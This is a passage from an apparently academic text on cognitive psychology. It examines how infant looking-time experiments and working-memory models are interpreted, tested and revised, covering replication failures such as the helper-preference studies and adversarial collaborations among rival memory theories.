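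Rosenholtz's and Kieras and Meyer's models can also explain many search times without assuming that attention moves from item to item. The best evidence for such movement comes from electrical recordings from people and monkeys, described in *Visual attention*, in which attention appears to shift between possible targets during a search. The recordings show that attention can move in this way, but not that every slow search depends on such movement or that the features would stay uncombined without it.

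Something other than the eye also seems to limit what people can process. Rosenholtz accepts this and, in *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020), proposes that the limit is on how complex a decision people can make about what they see. Her critics object that she hasn't specified how to measure that complexity. Until someone does, it will be difficult to predict which tasks should exceed the limit and to test the proposal against explanations based on selective attention.

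## What can infants' looking times show about what infants expect?

Researchers can't instruct a baby or ask what it saw, and a young baby has little control over its hands, so they measure where it looks and for how long. McCormick describes a well-known finding in which a toy car moves behind a box and doesn't come out on the other side. Babies past a certain age react with surprise, which he takes to be equivalent, in some sense, to a belief that physical objects don't just vanish. Inferring such a belief from a long look takes several steps, and psychologists have disagreed about those steps since the 1980s.

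### Three procedures

In *preferential looking*, an experimenter shows an infant two things, usually side by side, and compares how long the infant looks at each. Researchers first tried it on an infant chimpanzee, according to *The use of gaze to study cognition*. If infants consistently look longer at one thing, they can tell the two apart. The absence of a consistent difference in looking time is inconclusive, because infants may see how the things differ but have no preference.

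*Habituation* gets round this by creating a preference. The experimenter shows the same thing repeatedly until the infant's looking time drops, often to half its initial length, and then shows something else. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed the change and must have remembered what came before.

In the third procedure, *violation of expectation*, infants see two events, one of which breaks a rule they may or may not know. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) gives a simple example from 1993. A gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and in both cases the box stayed where it was. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the box in mid-air. When the hand kept hold of the box, they looked equally long at both positions. Researchers have since used the procedure to study what infants expect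 about numbers, fairness and other people's false beliefs, and computer scientists have adapted it to test AI systems.

Each procedure needs its own linking hypothesis. Yurovsky, Hidaka and Wu (2012) point out in *Quantitative Linking Hypotheses for Infant Eye Movements* that researchers commit themselves to one even if they never state it. Researchers assume that infants look less in a habituation experiment because they have taken in what they saw, and look longer in a violation-of-expectation experiment because they have noticed something surprising.

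### Newborns and faces

In 1975 Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu tested 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. They slowly moved head-shaped boards in an arc in front of each baby. One board showed a simple face, others showed the same features in the wrong places, and one was blank. The babies turned their eyes and heads furthest to follow the face.

Many psychologists ignored or doubted this result until 1991, when Mark Johnson and his colleagues replicated it in babies less than an hour old. They also used another technique to follow the preference over the first five months and found that it declined during the second. This is odd if babies have a single system for faces that gradually improves, since such a system shouldn't lose an ability it had at birth.

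Johnson and John Morton therefore proposed two components:

1. *Conspec* works from birth. It holds a rough plan of a face, with dark patches where the eyes and mouth should be, and directs the baby's gaze towards anything that fits.
2. *Conlern* learns what faces look like from the examples that Conspec brings into view. It begins to control looking in the second month, when the newborn's tracking response fades.

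A newborn with this organisation needs no idea of what a face is. Conspec may contain even less information than Johnson and Morton thought. Chiara Turati, Francesca Simion and their colleagues later found that newborns also prefer patterns that look nothing like faces, if more of the elements are in the upper half. A general preference for top-heavy patterns would direct a baby's gaze to faces almost as well as a plan of a face would, because few other things near a newborn's eyes are top-heavy. The two proposals differ over what the first component contains, and only tests with artificial patterns can distinguish between them.

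### The drawbridge

Jean Piaget had observed that infants under eight or nine months don't usually search for an object they have watched someone hide. He concluded that they can't represent it once it is out of sight. But a baby might remember the object and be unable to organise a search. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman looked for a test that didn't involve searching, and in 1985 they published what became known as the drawbridge experiment:

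1. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing up from the table and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they had habituated to it.
2. The experimenters put a box in the screen's path. As the screen rose, it hid the box.
3. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it would have met the box.
4. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone.

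The infants looked significantly longer at the impossible event. In 1987 Baillargeon found the same result in four-and-a-half-month-olds, and in three-and-a-half-month-olds who had habituated quickly.

In this design the impossible movement was the *familiar* one, since infants had watched the full swing over and over. If they simply preferred what was new, they should have looked longer when the screen stopped early. The full argument from the looking times to the infants' minds has these steps:

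1. Infants looked longer at the full swing.
2. Its familiarity, its novelty or the amount of movement in it does not explain this.
3. So the full swing surprised them.
4. It surprised them because they expected the screen to stop.
5. They expected it to stop because they represented the box behind it and assumed that one solid thing can't pass through another.

Only the first step is an observation. The controls have to support the second step, and the linking hypothesis supplies the third. The last two steps describe the kind of organisation that would produce the surprise.

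### One doll and another doll

In 1992 Karen Wynn used the same kind of reasoning to study number. Five-month-old infants saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand visibly placed a second doll behind the screen. Then the screen dropped to show either two dolls or one. Other infants started with two dolls and saw the hand take one away.

| What infants saw | Correct result | Result they looked at longer |
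|---|---|---|
| One doll, then one added | Two dolls | One doll |
| Two dolls, then one removed | One doll | Two dolls |

In a further experiment, infants saw one doll added to another and were then shown either two dolls or three. They looked longer at three. Wynn concluded that infants work out the exact result of simple sums. This fits the *core knowledge* theory, associated with Spelke, on which infants are born with a few specialised systems for reasoning about things such as objects, agents and number. But infants may instead keep a separate mental record of each doll and notice when the records don't match the dolls. In that case they would be tracking objects and wouldn't need a concept of two.

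Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks suggested in 2002 that the infants did neither. They proposed that infants tend to look longer at what is familiar and at displays with more objects. Infants in the addition group saw one doll at the start of every trial, and infants in the subtraction group saw two. Familiarity therefore predicts both results in the table, and a preference for more objects explains why infants looked longer at three dolls than at two. When Cohen and Marks showed infants a wider range of outcomes, from no dolls to three, the looking times fit these two tendencies better than they fit arithmetic.

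Replications of Wynn's experiment have also had mixed results. Tony Simon, Susan Hespos and Philippe Rochat found the effect in 1995, even when the experimenters secretly swapped one doll for a different one. Ann Wakeley, Susan Rivera and Jonas Langer did not find it in 2000. The experiment is weaker evidence than the drawbridge experiment, both for this reason and because the wrong number of dolls was always the number infants had seen at the start.

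### Familiarity, novelty and the controls

It may seem strange to explain longer looking by familiarity, when habituation depends on infants getting bored. But infants often prefer a familiar thing until they have finished taking it in, and only then turn to something new. Margoni and colleagues cite an experiment that Susan Rose and others published in 1982, in which infants saw an object for a set time and then saw it next to a new one:

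| Age | Preferred the familiar object after | Preferred the new object after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 6.5 months | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |

*Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* describes a later study in which older infants also moved on to new things sooner. Researchers usually attribute this to faster visual processing.

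Richard Bogartz and his colleagues used this shift to reinterpret the drawbridge result. If infants hadn't finished taking in the full swing, they would look longer at it in the test, whether or not it was impossible. In 1998, Marshall Haith argued more generally that researchers should rule out every perceptual explanation before attributing any reasoning to infants. He thought an odd event might produce only a vague unease.

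The drawbridge experiments included controls in which the box stood to one side of the screen or was absent. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Box in the screen's path | Box to one side, or no box |
|---|---|---|
| Infants expect the box to stop the screen | Longer at full swing | No difference |
| Infants prefer the familiar movement | Longer at full swing | Longer at full swing |
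| Infants prefer the new movement | Longer at short swing | Longer at short swing |

The first explanation predicts that infants in these controls would look longer at the full swing, but they didn't. The familiarity explanation also fits poorly with the youngest group's results. It predicts that infants who had not habituated would most strongly prefer the full swing, but they looked equally at both events, while the fast habituators looked longer at the full swing. Margoni and colleagues add that many later experiments had no habituation phase, so infants had nothing to become familiar with.

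A single control can't exclude every alternative explanation, as an experiment with toy rabbits illustrates. Infants of five and a half months watched a tall rabbit and a short one pass behind a screen. They then watched the rabbits pass behind a screen that had a high window, where the tall rabbit should have appeared but didn't. Infants looked longer at this than at the short rabbit passing. Bogartz and his colleagues proposed that infants attended only to a thin strip of the screen, level with the rabbit's face. The window cut through this strip for the tall rabbit but not for the short one, so only the tall rabbit's strip looked new.

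This explanation doesn't assume that infants have expectations, but it requires them to overlook a window seven times the size of the rabbit's face, even while there was nothing to look at but the screen. It also doesn't explain why the empty window no longer held infants' attention once the experimenters had shown them two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. Presumably they thought one rabbit had stopped behind the left side of the screen and the other had come out from the right.

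In another experiment, by Yuyan Luo and colleagues, a box vanished from behind a screen while a second screen stood nearby. Six-month-olds looked longer if they had learned that the box couldn't move by itself, but not if they had seen it move on its own. In the second case, they responded as though the box might have slipped behind the second screen.

These variations are better evidence than the original looking times because infants' reactions changed with what they had learned about the objects, even though the test events were the same. Pylyshyn's test for cognitive penetrability relies on the same kind of evidence. Someone who favours perceptual explanations would need one for the rabbits, another for the moving box, and more for other experiments of this kind. That is possible, but each new explanation makes the overall perceptual account less convincing.

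### What infants fail to notice

If looking times only showed that infants are cleverer than Piaget thought, they would say little about how infants' minds are organised. The failures are more useful for that. Here is roughly when infants begin to look longer if a tall object disappears completely in a place too short to hide it:

| Where the tall object disappears | Age |
|---|---|
| Behind a short screen | 3.5 months |
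| Inside a short container | 7.5 months |
| Under a short cover | 12 months |
| Inside a short tube | 14 months |

An infant with one general rule about height should succeed with all four at about the same age. Baillargeon and her colleagues explain the gaps by proposing that infants assume from early on that objects continue to exist with the same properties, but at first record few of those properties when they watch an event. Infants learn which properties matter separately for each kind of event. An infant who doesn't yet record an object's height when it goes into a container can't compare it with the container's height, so the object's disappearance doesn't violate any expectation.

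This risks making the general assumption impossible to refute, since a researcher can always say that the infant failed to record the relevant property. But the scheme also predicts that infants should succeed at a younger age if something prompts them to record that property. Before about eleven and a half months, infants usually don't react when a green ball passes behind a narrow screen and comes out red. In 2007 Teresa Wilcox and colleagues found that infants aged ten and a half months did react if they had handled both balls beforehand.

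The scheme also predicts the opposite mistake, in which infants look longer at an event that is possible. At about six and a half months, infants seem to learn that a box will stay up if at least half of its base rests on something. This rule wrongly implies that a box supported only under the middle third of its base will fall. As the rule predicts, infants of seven and a half months looked longer when such a box *didn't* fall. It is hard to call this a reaction to an impossible event, since the event was possible. It could still be a reaction to a rare one, as infants may not have seen many boxes balanced on narrow supports.

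### Formal models of looking

Most linking hypotheses about infants predict only whether looking will go up or down. Gregor Schöner and Esther Thelen's 2006 model of the drawbridge experiments is more precise. Its two main processes are activation, which drives looking at an event, and inhibition, which builds up during looking and eventually ends it. Inhibition carries over to similar events, so the model habituates. No part of the model represents a hidden box or the rule that solids can't pass through each other.

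*Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) reports that the model reproduced the drawbridge results and accounted for effects of test-event order that had puzzled researchers. The model also implied that small changes in timing, the number of trials or the habituation criterion could radically change the outcome.

Suppose two psychologists accept the same looking times. One assumes that looking measures surprise and infers a mind that represents hidden boxes, while the other assumes that looking is the balance of activation and inhibition and infers a mind that may represent only what is in view. More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, because they disagree about what the data measure. They need an experiment in which the two assumptions predict different looking times. The rabbit hint is a good candidate, since Schöner and Thelen's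 model would need something extra to explain why seeing two rabbits should make an empty window less interesting.

Yurovsky and colleagues propose a general way to make such comparisons. The researcher writes each theory as a model that gives a probability to every pattern of looking, and compares the models using Bayes' theorem, as Davies did for theories with one route and with two. Simpler models can start with a higher probability. The method doesn't require looking to rise or fall steadily with learning, so it can allow for a preference that shifts from familiar things to new ones. It also sorts infants into groups if some seem to follow a different pattern from others.

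They applied it to an experiment by Rachel Wu and Natasha Kirkham, in which eight-month-olds could learn which sound went with which places on a screen. In some conditions a face turned towards one of the objects, or a red square flashed around it. The standard analysis found reliable learning only with the face. The new analysis found signs of learning that the standard one had missed, and suggested that the square interfered by competing for infants' attention. The conclusion about whether the infants had learned anything therefore depended on the choice of linking hypothesis.

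### Is surprise just another kind of novelty?

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the linking hypothesis on a large scale. They combined 76 studies of what infants understand about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, and calculated two differences for each study:

violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

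novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking on the last habituation trial

The second difference measures only the response to novelty, because the expected event looks new but breaks no rule. If the violation effect were just a stronger response to novelty, anything that affects one should affect the other.

| | Violation effect | Novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 2.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
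| Standardised size | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Studies in which it was above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| Larger in infants who habituated faster? | No | Yes |
| Changed with age? | Smaller in older infants | No |

The violation effect is therefore real on average, though small. The studies averaged only 25 infants each, so they would often miss an effect this small. One test for publication bias suggested that some weak or negative results were missing, and another did not. Correcting for the possible bias reduced the estimated effect to between 0.17 and 0.23, still clearly above zero.

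Kunin and colleagues consider the habituation result their strongest evidence that the two effects have different sources. It counts against explaining violation effects by novelty, but not against every perceptual explanation. For example, if infants liked watching large movements, that preference might not depend on how quickly they habituated either, so individual experiments still need their own controls.

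Other measures might separate surprise from novelty more directly. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, habituated six-month-olds to an object and then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time increased in both cases, but *social looking* (looking towards other people) increased more after the secret switch. If this result holds up, social looking is better evidence of surprise than looking time is.

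Pupil responses have been less informative so far. Chen and Westermann (2018), in *Different novelties revealed by infants’ pupillary responses*, found that the pupils of 15-month-olds widened quickly for new sights and sounds, and more slowly for new combinations of familiar ones. Ten-month-olds showed only the quick response. The title of another study states its result: *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect in the pupillary responses of 9- to 10-month-olds*.

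### Should psychologists give up the method?

Paulus accepts preferential looking, where the conclusion stays close to the measurement, but thinks the violation-of-expectation method needs too many extra assumptions. People stare out of fear, desire or disgust as well as surprise, so longer looking is weak evidence of surprise, and surprise is weak evidence of any particular piece of knowledge. We can often find out what an adult's stare means by asking or by watching what they do next, but researchers usually can't do either in a laboratory study of infants.

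Paulus also worries that nobody can check the results against ordinary behaviour. Intelligence tests are at least meant to measure something people show in daily life. Infants don't form hierarchies or discuss other people's beliefs, yet researchers credit them with understanding both. Even older children seem to lack some of these abilities when researchers test them with search tasks or questions. Researchers usually reply that those tasks are too demanding, and Paulus asks how anyone could show them to be wrong.

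Margoni and colleagues reply that he blames the method for interpretations he doesn't like. The method shows that infants distinguish two events in a particular way, and psychologists can then propose rich or modest explanations, as they do for any other data. They use "surprise" only to mean that an infant has detected a violation, so it doesn't matter that infants rarely *look* surprised. They argue that young infants can represent a hidden object, and can perform the actions needed to fetch a visible one, but don't search for hidden objects because they can't yet do both at once.

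Their answer about search is testable, because it predicts that infants should do better when a task reduces either demand. Paulus is right that an appeal to difficulty explains nothing without such a test. He is less convincing about the method as a whole, because his objections to the link between looking and surprise are strongest against a single pair of looking times and much weaker against a series of experiments in which hints and prior experience change infants' reactions in predicted ways. Baillargeon helped to invent the method, and she and her co-authors say that their review is not neutral, but the experiments they describe are a stronger defence of the method than their point about interpretation.

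Both sides agree that looking times are a crude measure. Richard Aslin and József Fiser argued in 2005 that looking times can support only yes-or-no conclusions, and Margoni and colleagues accept this. Nobody knows how much surprise a second of looking represents, so if infants look four seconds longer at one violation and two seconds longer at another, we can't conclude that the first surprised them twice as much. Sternberg, by contrast, could treat 38 milliseconds as the time for one comparison.

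### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known claim about infants' social understanding comes from an experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. On some trials a helper pushed it up, and on others a hinderer pushed it down. After habituating to these scenes, the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants judge individuals by how they treat others.

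*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposes a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and social cues, and concluded that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal at the top.

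In experiments with similar scenes, infants have sometimes looked longer at the expected event and sometimes at the unexpected one. In a 2003 experiment by Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues, 12-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the helper, which is the event they should have expected. In later versions the characters had eyes, and infants looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer. Margoni and colleagues tentatively suggest that infants in the first version were also trying to work out which way the eyeless characters were facing, and so concentrated on the event that was easier to follow. If longer looking can mean either that an event was unexpected or that it was expected and easier to follow, researchers need to say in advance which they predict.

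Several laboratories then failed to replicate the preference for helpers:

- Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a related experiment in which a puppet tried to open a box. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt reproduced the preference.
- Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly half of their 32 infants, aged 14 to 16 months, chose the helper.

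The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together. Kelsey Lucca and her colleagues reported the results in 2025. Their final analysis included 567 infants, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories. When the climber was a character, 49 per cent of infants chose the helper. When an inanimate object took the climber's place, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

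ManyBabies does sometimes find an effect. Its first project, published in 2020, tested 2,329 infants and confirmed that they prefer to listen to the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The effect was about half as large as an earlier meta-analysis had suggested.

### What a failed replication takes away

We can use Bayes' theorem to estimate how much these results should change our minds. Suppose one theory predicts that 70 per cent of infants will choose the helper and another predicts that 50 per cent will. The 2007 result for ten-month-olds, 14 out of 16, is about 40 times as probable on the first theory. Schlingloff and colleagues' result, 16 out of 32, is about 16 times as probable on the second. If the same percentage applies at both ages, the two results together still favour the first theory, but only by about 2.5 to 1, so one failed replication of this size removes most of the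 original support.

The ManyBabies result does reverse it. Just under half of about 300 infants chose the helper in the social condition, which would be practically impossible if the true figure were 70 per cent. But a weak preference is harder to exclude, because the same result favours chance over a true figure of 55 per cent by only about 7 to 1. Lucca and her colleagues therefore concluded that the preference is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

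This removes the main reason to include a component that evaluates helpers by six months in a scheme of the infant mind. Such a component could still exist, because the hill scene might be a poor way to engage it. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a positive result using a scene with a ball and measuring looking instead of reaching. Margoni and an earlier co-author had already noted that the ball scene may produce a larger effect. But a claim that the component can be detected only at eleven months, in one scene and on one measure, is much narrower than the claim made in 2007.

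The rest of the scheme could still be right even if infants don't prefer helpers. To prefer a helper, an infant must recognise that the climber is trying to reach the top, and separate experiments suggest that infants can do this. In 1995 György Gergely and his colleagues habituated 12-month-olds to a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. When they took the barrier away, infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. Infants didn't look longer at the jump if the barrier had never been in the circle's way. The infants seem to have understood that the small circle was trying to reach the large one.

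## What happens to a scheme when new data contradict it?

When several laboratories failed to find that infants prefer helpers, psychologists lost their main reason to posit a component that evaluates them. Most contrary results leave more room for argument, because researchers can usually change one part of a scheme and keep the rest. They have at least six options:

- *Reject the datum.* Many psychologists ignored the report that newborns follow faces until others replicated it 16 years later.
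- *Change the linking hypothesis.* In Guided Search, the slope of a visual search is no longer the time it takes to check one item.
- *Adjust a parameter.* Dell later gave his naming network separate connection strengths for meaning and for sound.
- *Add or reroute a connection.* Dell also let sounds pass activation back to words.
- *Split or merge components.* Johnson and Morton posited two components for faces instead of a single one.
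- *Replace the vocabulary.* Rumelhart and McClelland described the past tense in terms of weighted connections instead of a rule and a memory.

Logic alone can't choose among these options, because no scheme predicts behaviour by itself. KF, the patient who could hardly repeat two spoken digits, should have learned new pairs of words badly only if all of these were true:

1. Information reaches long-term memory only through a short-term store (S).
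2. Repeating digits measures how well that store works (L).
3. The damage to KF's store was severe enough to hold up learning (P).
4. The testers recorded his performance accurately (D).

If S, L, P and D together imply a poor learning score, then a normal score implies only that at least one of them is false:

¬S ∨ ¬L ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬D

A defender of the short-term store could reject L and say that KF had trouble producing speech rather than storing it. She could also reject P and say that even a tiny store is enough to learn one pair at a time. Researchers need further evidence to choose between these replies, and those who study short-term memory have looked for it.

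### KF and the route into long-term memory

Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed the scheme that KF's case contradicted in 1968. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, describes how it handles a printed word:

1. A visual store holds the word for less than a second.
2. Control processes translate it into sound and put it in a short-term store for verbal material.
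3. Rehearsal keeps the word there while the system copies it into long-term memory.

Patients like HM supported the division into two stores, whereas KF showed the opposite pattern of impairment. Logie adds that KF remembered more items when he saw them than when he heard them, and that some of his mistakes depended on how the items looked. These results suggested that learning can bypass the verbal store, and that people may have a separate store for what they see. Atkinson and Shiffrin had mentioned both possibilities without pursuing them.

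In Logie's own scheme, what people see and hear first activates knowledge in long-term memory, and only the result enters working memory, the small amount of information people keep ready for what they are doing. His evidence for this new route came from healthy people as well as from KF. A reader has to know how to pronounce a printed word before storing it as a sound. In one experiment, people looked for two seconds at a drawing that could be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. After seeing one animal, they couldn't find the other in their mental image, but they noticed it when they saw the drawing again. Their image apparently already included an interpretation, which must have come from stored knowledge.

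### Several components instead of one store

KF's case also raised doubts about whether people use the short-term store for reasoning and understanding language, because his short-term store was impaired but he had no general trouble with thinking. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch imitated his impairment in healthy people by giving them letters or digits to remember while they did another task.

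According to Logie, remembering three items did not affect reasoning or comprehension, and people still recalled the items. Six items reduced performance on both tasks. But the effect was modest, and Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018) note in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* that six items slowed people's answers without making them less accurate. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) report the same general pattern for reasoning, comprehension and learning lists of words.

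If one small store handled both memory and reasoning, filling it should have left almost no room for reasoning. Baddeley and Hitch therefore split it in two. The *phonological loop*, as it is now called, holds three or four words for about two seconds, or longer if the person silently rehearses them. The *central executive* controls attention, does the reasoning, and helps when a list is too long for the loop. On this scheme, KF had a damaged loop and an intact executive.

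Later experiments supported a third component, the *visuospatial sketchpad*. People did a visuospatial or a verbal memory task while keeping a stylus on a moving spot of light. Following the light disrupted the visuospatial task but not the verbal one, so people seemed to use different stores for the two tasks.

### The episodic buffer

Baddeley and Hitch at first allowed the executive to store information as well as process it. Early experiments gave little support to the trade-off between storage and processing that this implied, so Baddeley came to treat the executive as only a source of attention. That left the loop and the sketchpad as the only temporary stores, and neither could explain how people repeat a long sentence after hearing it once. People remember far more words from a sentence than the three or four the loop can hold, so something must combine the sounds with knowledge of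 the language. In 2000 Baddeley added the *episodic buffer*, a limited store for combinations of sounds, images and knowledge.

Baddeley's first version of the buffer made a risky prediction, even though a store for combinations could easily be used to explain any awkward result. In that version, information could enter the buffer only through the executive, so a demanding second task should impair memory for combinations of colour and shape more than memory for colours or shapes alone. Experiments by Baddeley, Hitch and Richard Allen found no such extra impairment. They got the same result when the colour and shape appeared in different places or at different times, and when people saw one and heard the other.

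Critics suggested that the loss for combinations was larger as a *proportion* of what people could remember. If a second task reduces memory for colours from 90 to 80 per cent and memory for combinations from 70 to 60 per cent, both fall by ten points, but the proportional losses are 11 and 14 per cent. Hitch and colleagues reanalysed their data this way and still found no extra loss for combinations. They kept the buffer but changed its connections, so that the other components could send information to it directly.

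### Cowan's rival scheme

Nelson Cowan's *embedded-processes* scheme, unlike Baddeley and Hitch's, has no separate stores for words and images. It treats short-term memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active. Within this part, a *focus of attention* holds about three to five items. Active information outside the focus fades, or similar new information interferes with it, unless the person rehearses it or attends to it again.

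This scheme doesn't readily explain how brain damage could ruin KF's short-term memory and leave his long-term memory intact. Sceptics have objected that patients like him are too rare to be reliable evidence, or may have subtle problems with language that nobody noticed. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) weakened both objections in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*. They tested ten patients, nine of whom had poor spans for digits, letters and words but could perceive, understand and produce words normally.

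*The phonological store of working memory*, a critique published in 2024, goes further and drops the store. It explains people's memory for lists by the processes they use to perceive and articulate speech. Researchers had identified about 20 patients with poor spans by 2019. The critique argues that these patients perform much like healthy people who have to repeat an irrelevant word while remembering a list. The patients may therefore have lost a way of rehearsing lists rather than a store for them. Bormann and colleagues' results don't exclude this, because someone can say single words normally and still be unable to rehearse a list.

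Cowan's scheme also has to explain how people remember a new sequence, such as the letters BLB, since activating old knowledge of B and L doesn't record their order. He accepts that this needs a mechanism for forming new associations, but thinks the mechanism may belong to memory in general. Hitch and colleagues report the objection that such a mechanism looks very much like a separate short-term memory. They also now equate the episodic buffer with the focus of attention, which makes the two schemes more alike.

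### Rivals agree on an experiment

Supporters of different schemes often use different methods, so each side can easily discount the other's results. Cowan and Logie therefore joined an *adversarial collaboration*, in which rivals design experiments together and record their predictions in advance. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos represented a third scheme, *time-based resource sharing*. They hold that attention switches between remembering and processing, and that memories fade while attention is elsewhere.

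Doherty and colleagues report four joint experiments with 192 people in Britain and Switzerland. Participants remembered a list of letters, spent ten seconds judging sums such as "3 + 5 = 8", and then recalled the letters. They also did each task alone. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of both tasks so that each person got about 80 per cent right on each one alone. If the tasks share a limited resource, people should do worse when they do both at once.

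People saw the letters in experiments 1 and 3 and heard them in experiments 2 and 4. In experiments 3 and 4 they also had to repeat "ba" throughout, including while the researchers set the difficulty, to stop them from rehearsing. The table shows the predicted and actual drops in performance when people combined the tasks. The drops are relative to the typical difference between people, with 0.2 counting as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

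| Task and experiment | Several components (Logie) | Resource sharing (Barrouillet and Camos) | Embedded processes (Cowan) | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 1 | Small | Medium | Large | 0.73 |
| Sums, 1 | None | Medium | Large | None |
| Letters, 2 | None | Medium | Medium | 1.21 |
| Sums, 2 | None | Medium | Medium | 0.43 |
| Letters, 3 | None or small | Medium | Larger than in 1 and 2 | 1.64 |
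| Sums, 3 | None | Large | None | None |
| Letters, 4 | None or small | At least as large as in 3 | Larger than in 2 | 1.32 |
| Sums, 4 | None or small | Some | None | 0.42 |

Logie's scheme underestimated the cost to memory every time, but its predictions for the sums were roughly right. The other two schemes predicted memory better but at first overestimated the cost to the sums. The researchers also emphasised different parts of results they all accepted. In experiment 1 the second task reduced recall by only about ten percentage points, so Logie's side emphasised how much people still remembered, while the others emphasised the loss.

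Another joint experiment tested people aged 18 to 81 and offered points for prioritising one task. Older and younger people were equally good at setting priorities, as Logie's scheme and the resource-sharing scheme predicted. But combining the tasks impaired older people's performance more than younger people's, which only Cowan's scheme predicted.

In *How do scientific views change?* (2020), Cowan, Belletier and colleagues describe the differences between the three schemes as still "rather entrenched". Each side made minor modifications, but nobody switched to a rival scheme. Cowan and colleagues suspect that if one group had obtained the same results alone, its paper would have favoured its own theory much more.

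Stubbornness only partly explains this. The rules required each side to predict every result, even those its theory implied little about, so a failed prediction didn't necessarily count against a central assumption. The collaboration did make one of the six responses, rejecting the data, much harder, because the participants had designed the experiments together. They had to argue about what the data meant instead.

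A later paper, *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, compared the same three schemes and again found that none predicted the full result, although only resource sharing correctly predicted that the type of judgement people made wouldn't affect the dual-task cost. *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* reports that this cost levels off in mid-life. It also describes a meta-analysis in which the age difference nearly disappeared when researchers matched the difficulty to each person, though some individual studies still find one. In *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory*, Pougeon, Camos and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much storage and processing interfere with each other, which would allow more exact predictions than "medium" or "large".

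Cowan and his colleagues' experience seems fairly typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### Good revisions and patches

Cowan and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A *progressive* revision helps a theory account for new evidence along with the old, while a *degenerating* one adds awkward assumptions just to protect the theory's core. Scientists tend to think their own revisions are progressive and their rivals' are not, so more specific criteria are useful.

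After experiment 2, Cowan's side proposed that people give priority to the sums, and that the sums displace a fixed number of letters from attention. If they displace one letter, someone remembering six loses a sixth of the list and someone remembering five loses a fifth. The revision therefore correctly predicted a larger proportional loss in experiment 3, where people repeated "ba", which reduces the number of letters they can remember. It also correctly predicted that performance on the sums would not suffer in that experiment. Its prediction about the sums in experiment 4 was wrong, and Cowan's side had said in advance that such a result would require further changes.

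Logie's side proposed that rehearsal had inflated people's spans in the first two experiments, making the lists too long for the verbal store. The researchers tested this by preventing rehearsal, but the memory impairment grew. Logie's side then suggested that people had turned to other memory tricks, and that the lists might still have been too long. This second explanation is a patch until someone tests it, for example by giving people three letters and checking whether the impairment disappears.

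A scheme becomes less convincing as it needs more added assumptions to fit new data. Cowan and colleagues imagine an investigator who thinks eyewitnesses are rarely reliable. She expects them to be reliable in police line-ups of types A and B, but not C, D or E. If they turn out to be reliable in C, she can make an exception and keep her theory. But if she later has to make exceptions for D and E as well, hardly anything remains of her claim. Counting assumptions is less useful for choosing between rival schemes. Cowan and colleagues couldn't agree whether two stores that follow similar rules are simpler than one general mechanism that handles everything.

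Removing an assumption can remove predictions, so it isn't always progress. Baddeley and Hitch once held that words in the phonological loop fade within about two seconds, partly because people remember fewer words when the words take longer to say. Other researchers have questioned both the effect and the fading. Hitch and colleagues now keep the loop but leave the cause of forgetting open. That is honest, but it makes the loop harder to refute, because the loop could lose information in several ways.

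Researchers inferred the loop from how people recall lists, and later found that it also helps explain how people learn new words. Children, especially young ones, tend to learn vocabulary faster if they are good at repeating invented words. Hitch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 79 samples, with more than 3,000 second-language learners, in which the loop and the executive contributed separately to learning. Such correlations don't prove that the loop causes the learning, since knowing more words also makes invented ones easier to repeat. But vocabulary was not part of the original evidence for the loop, so these findings support it better than another experiment with lists would.

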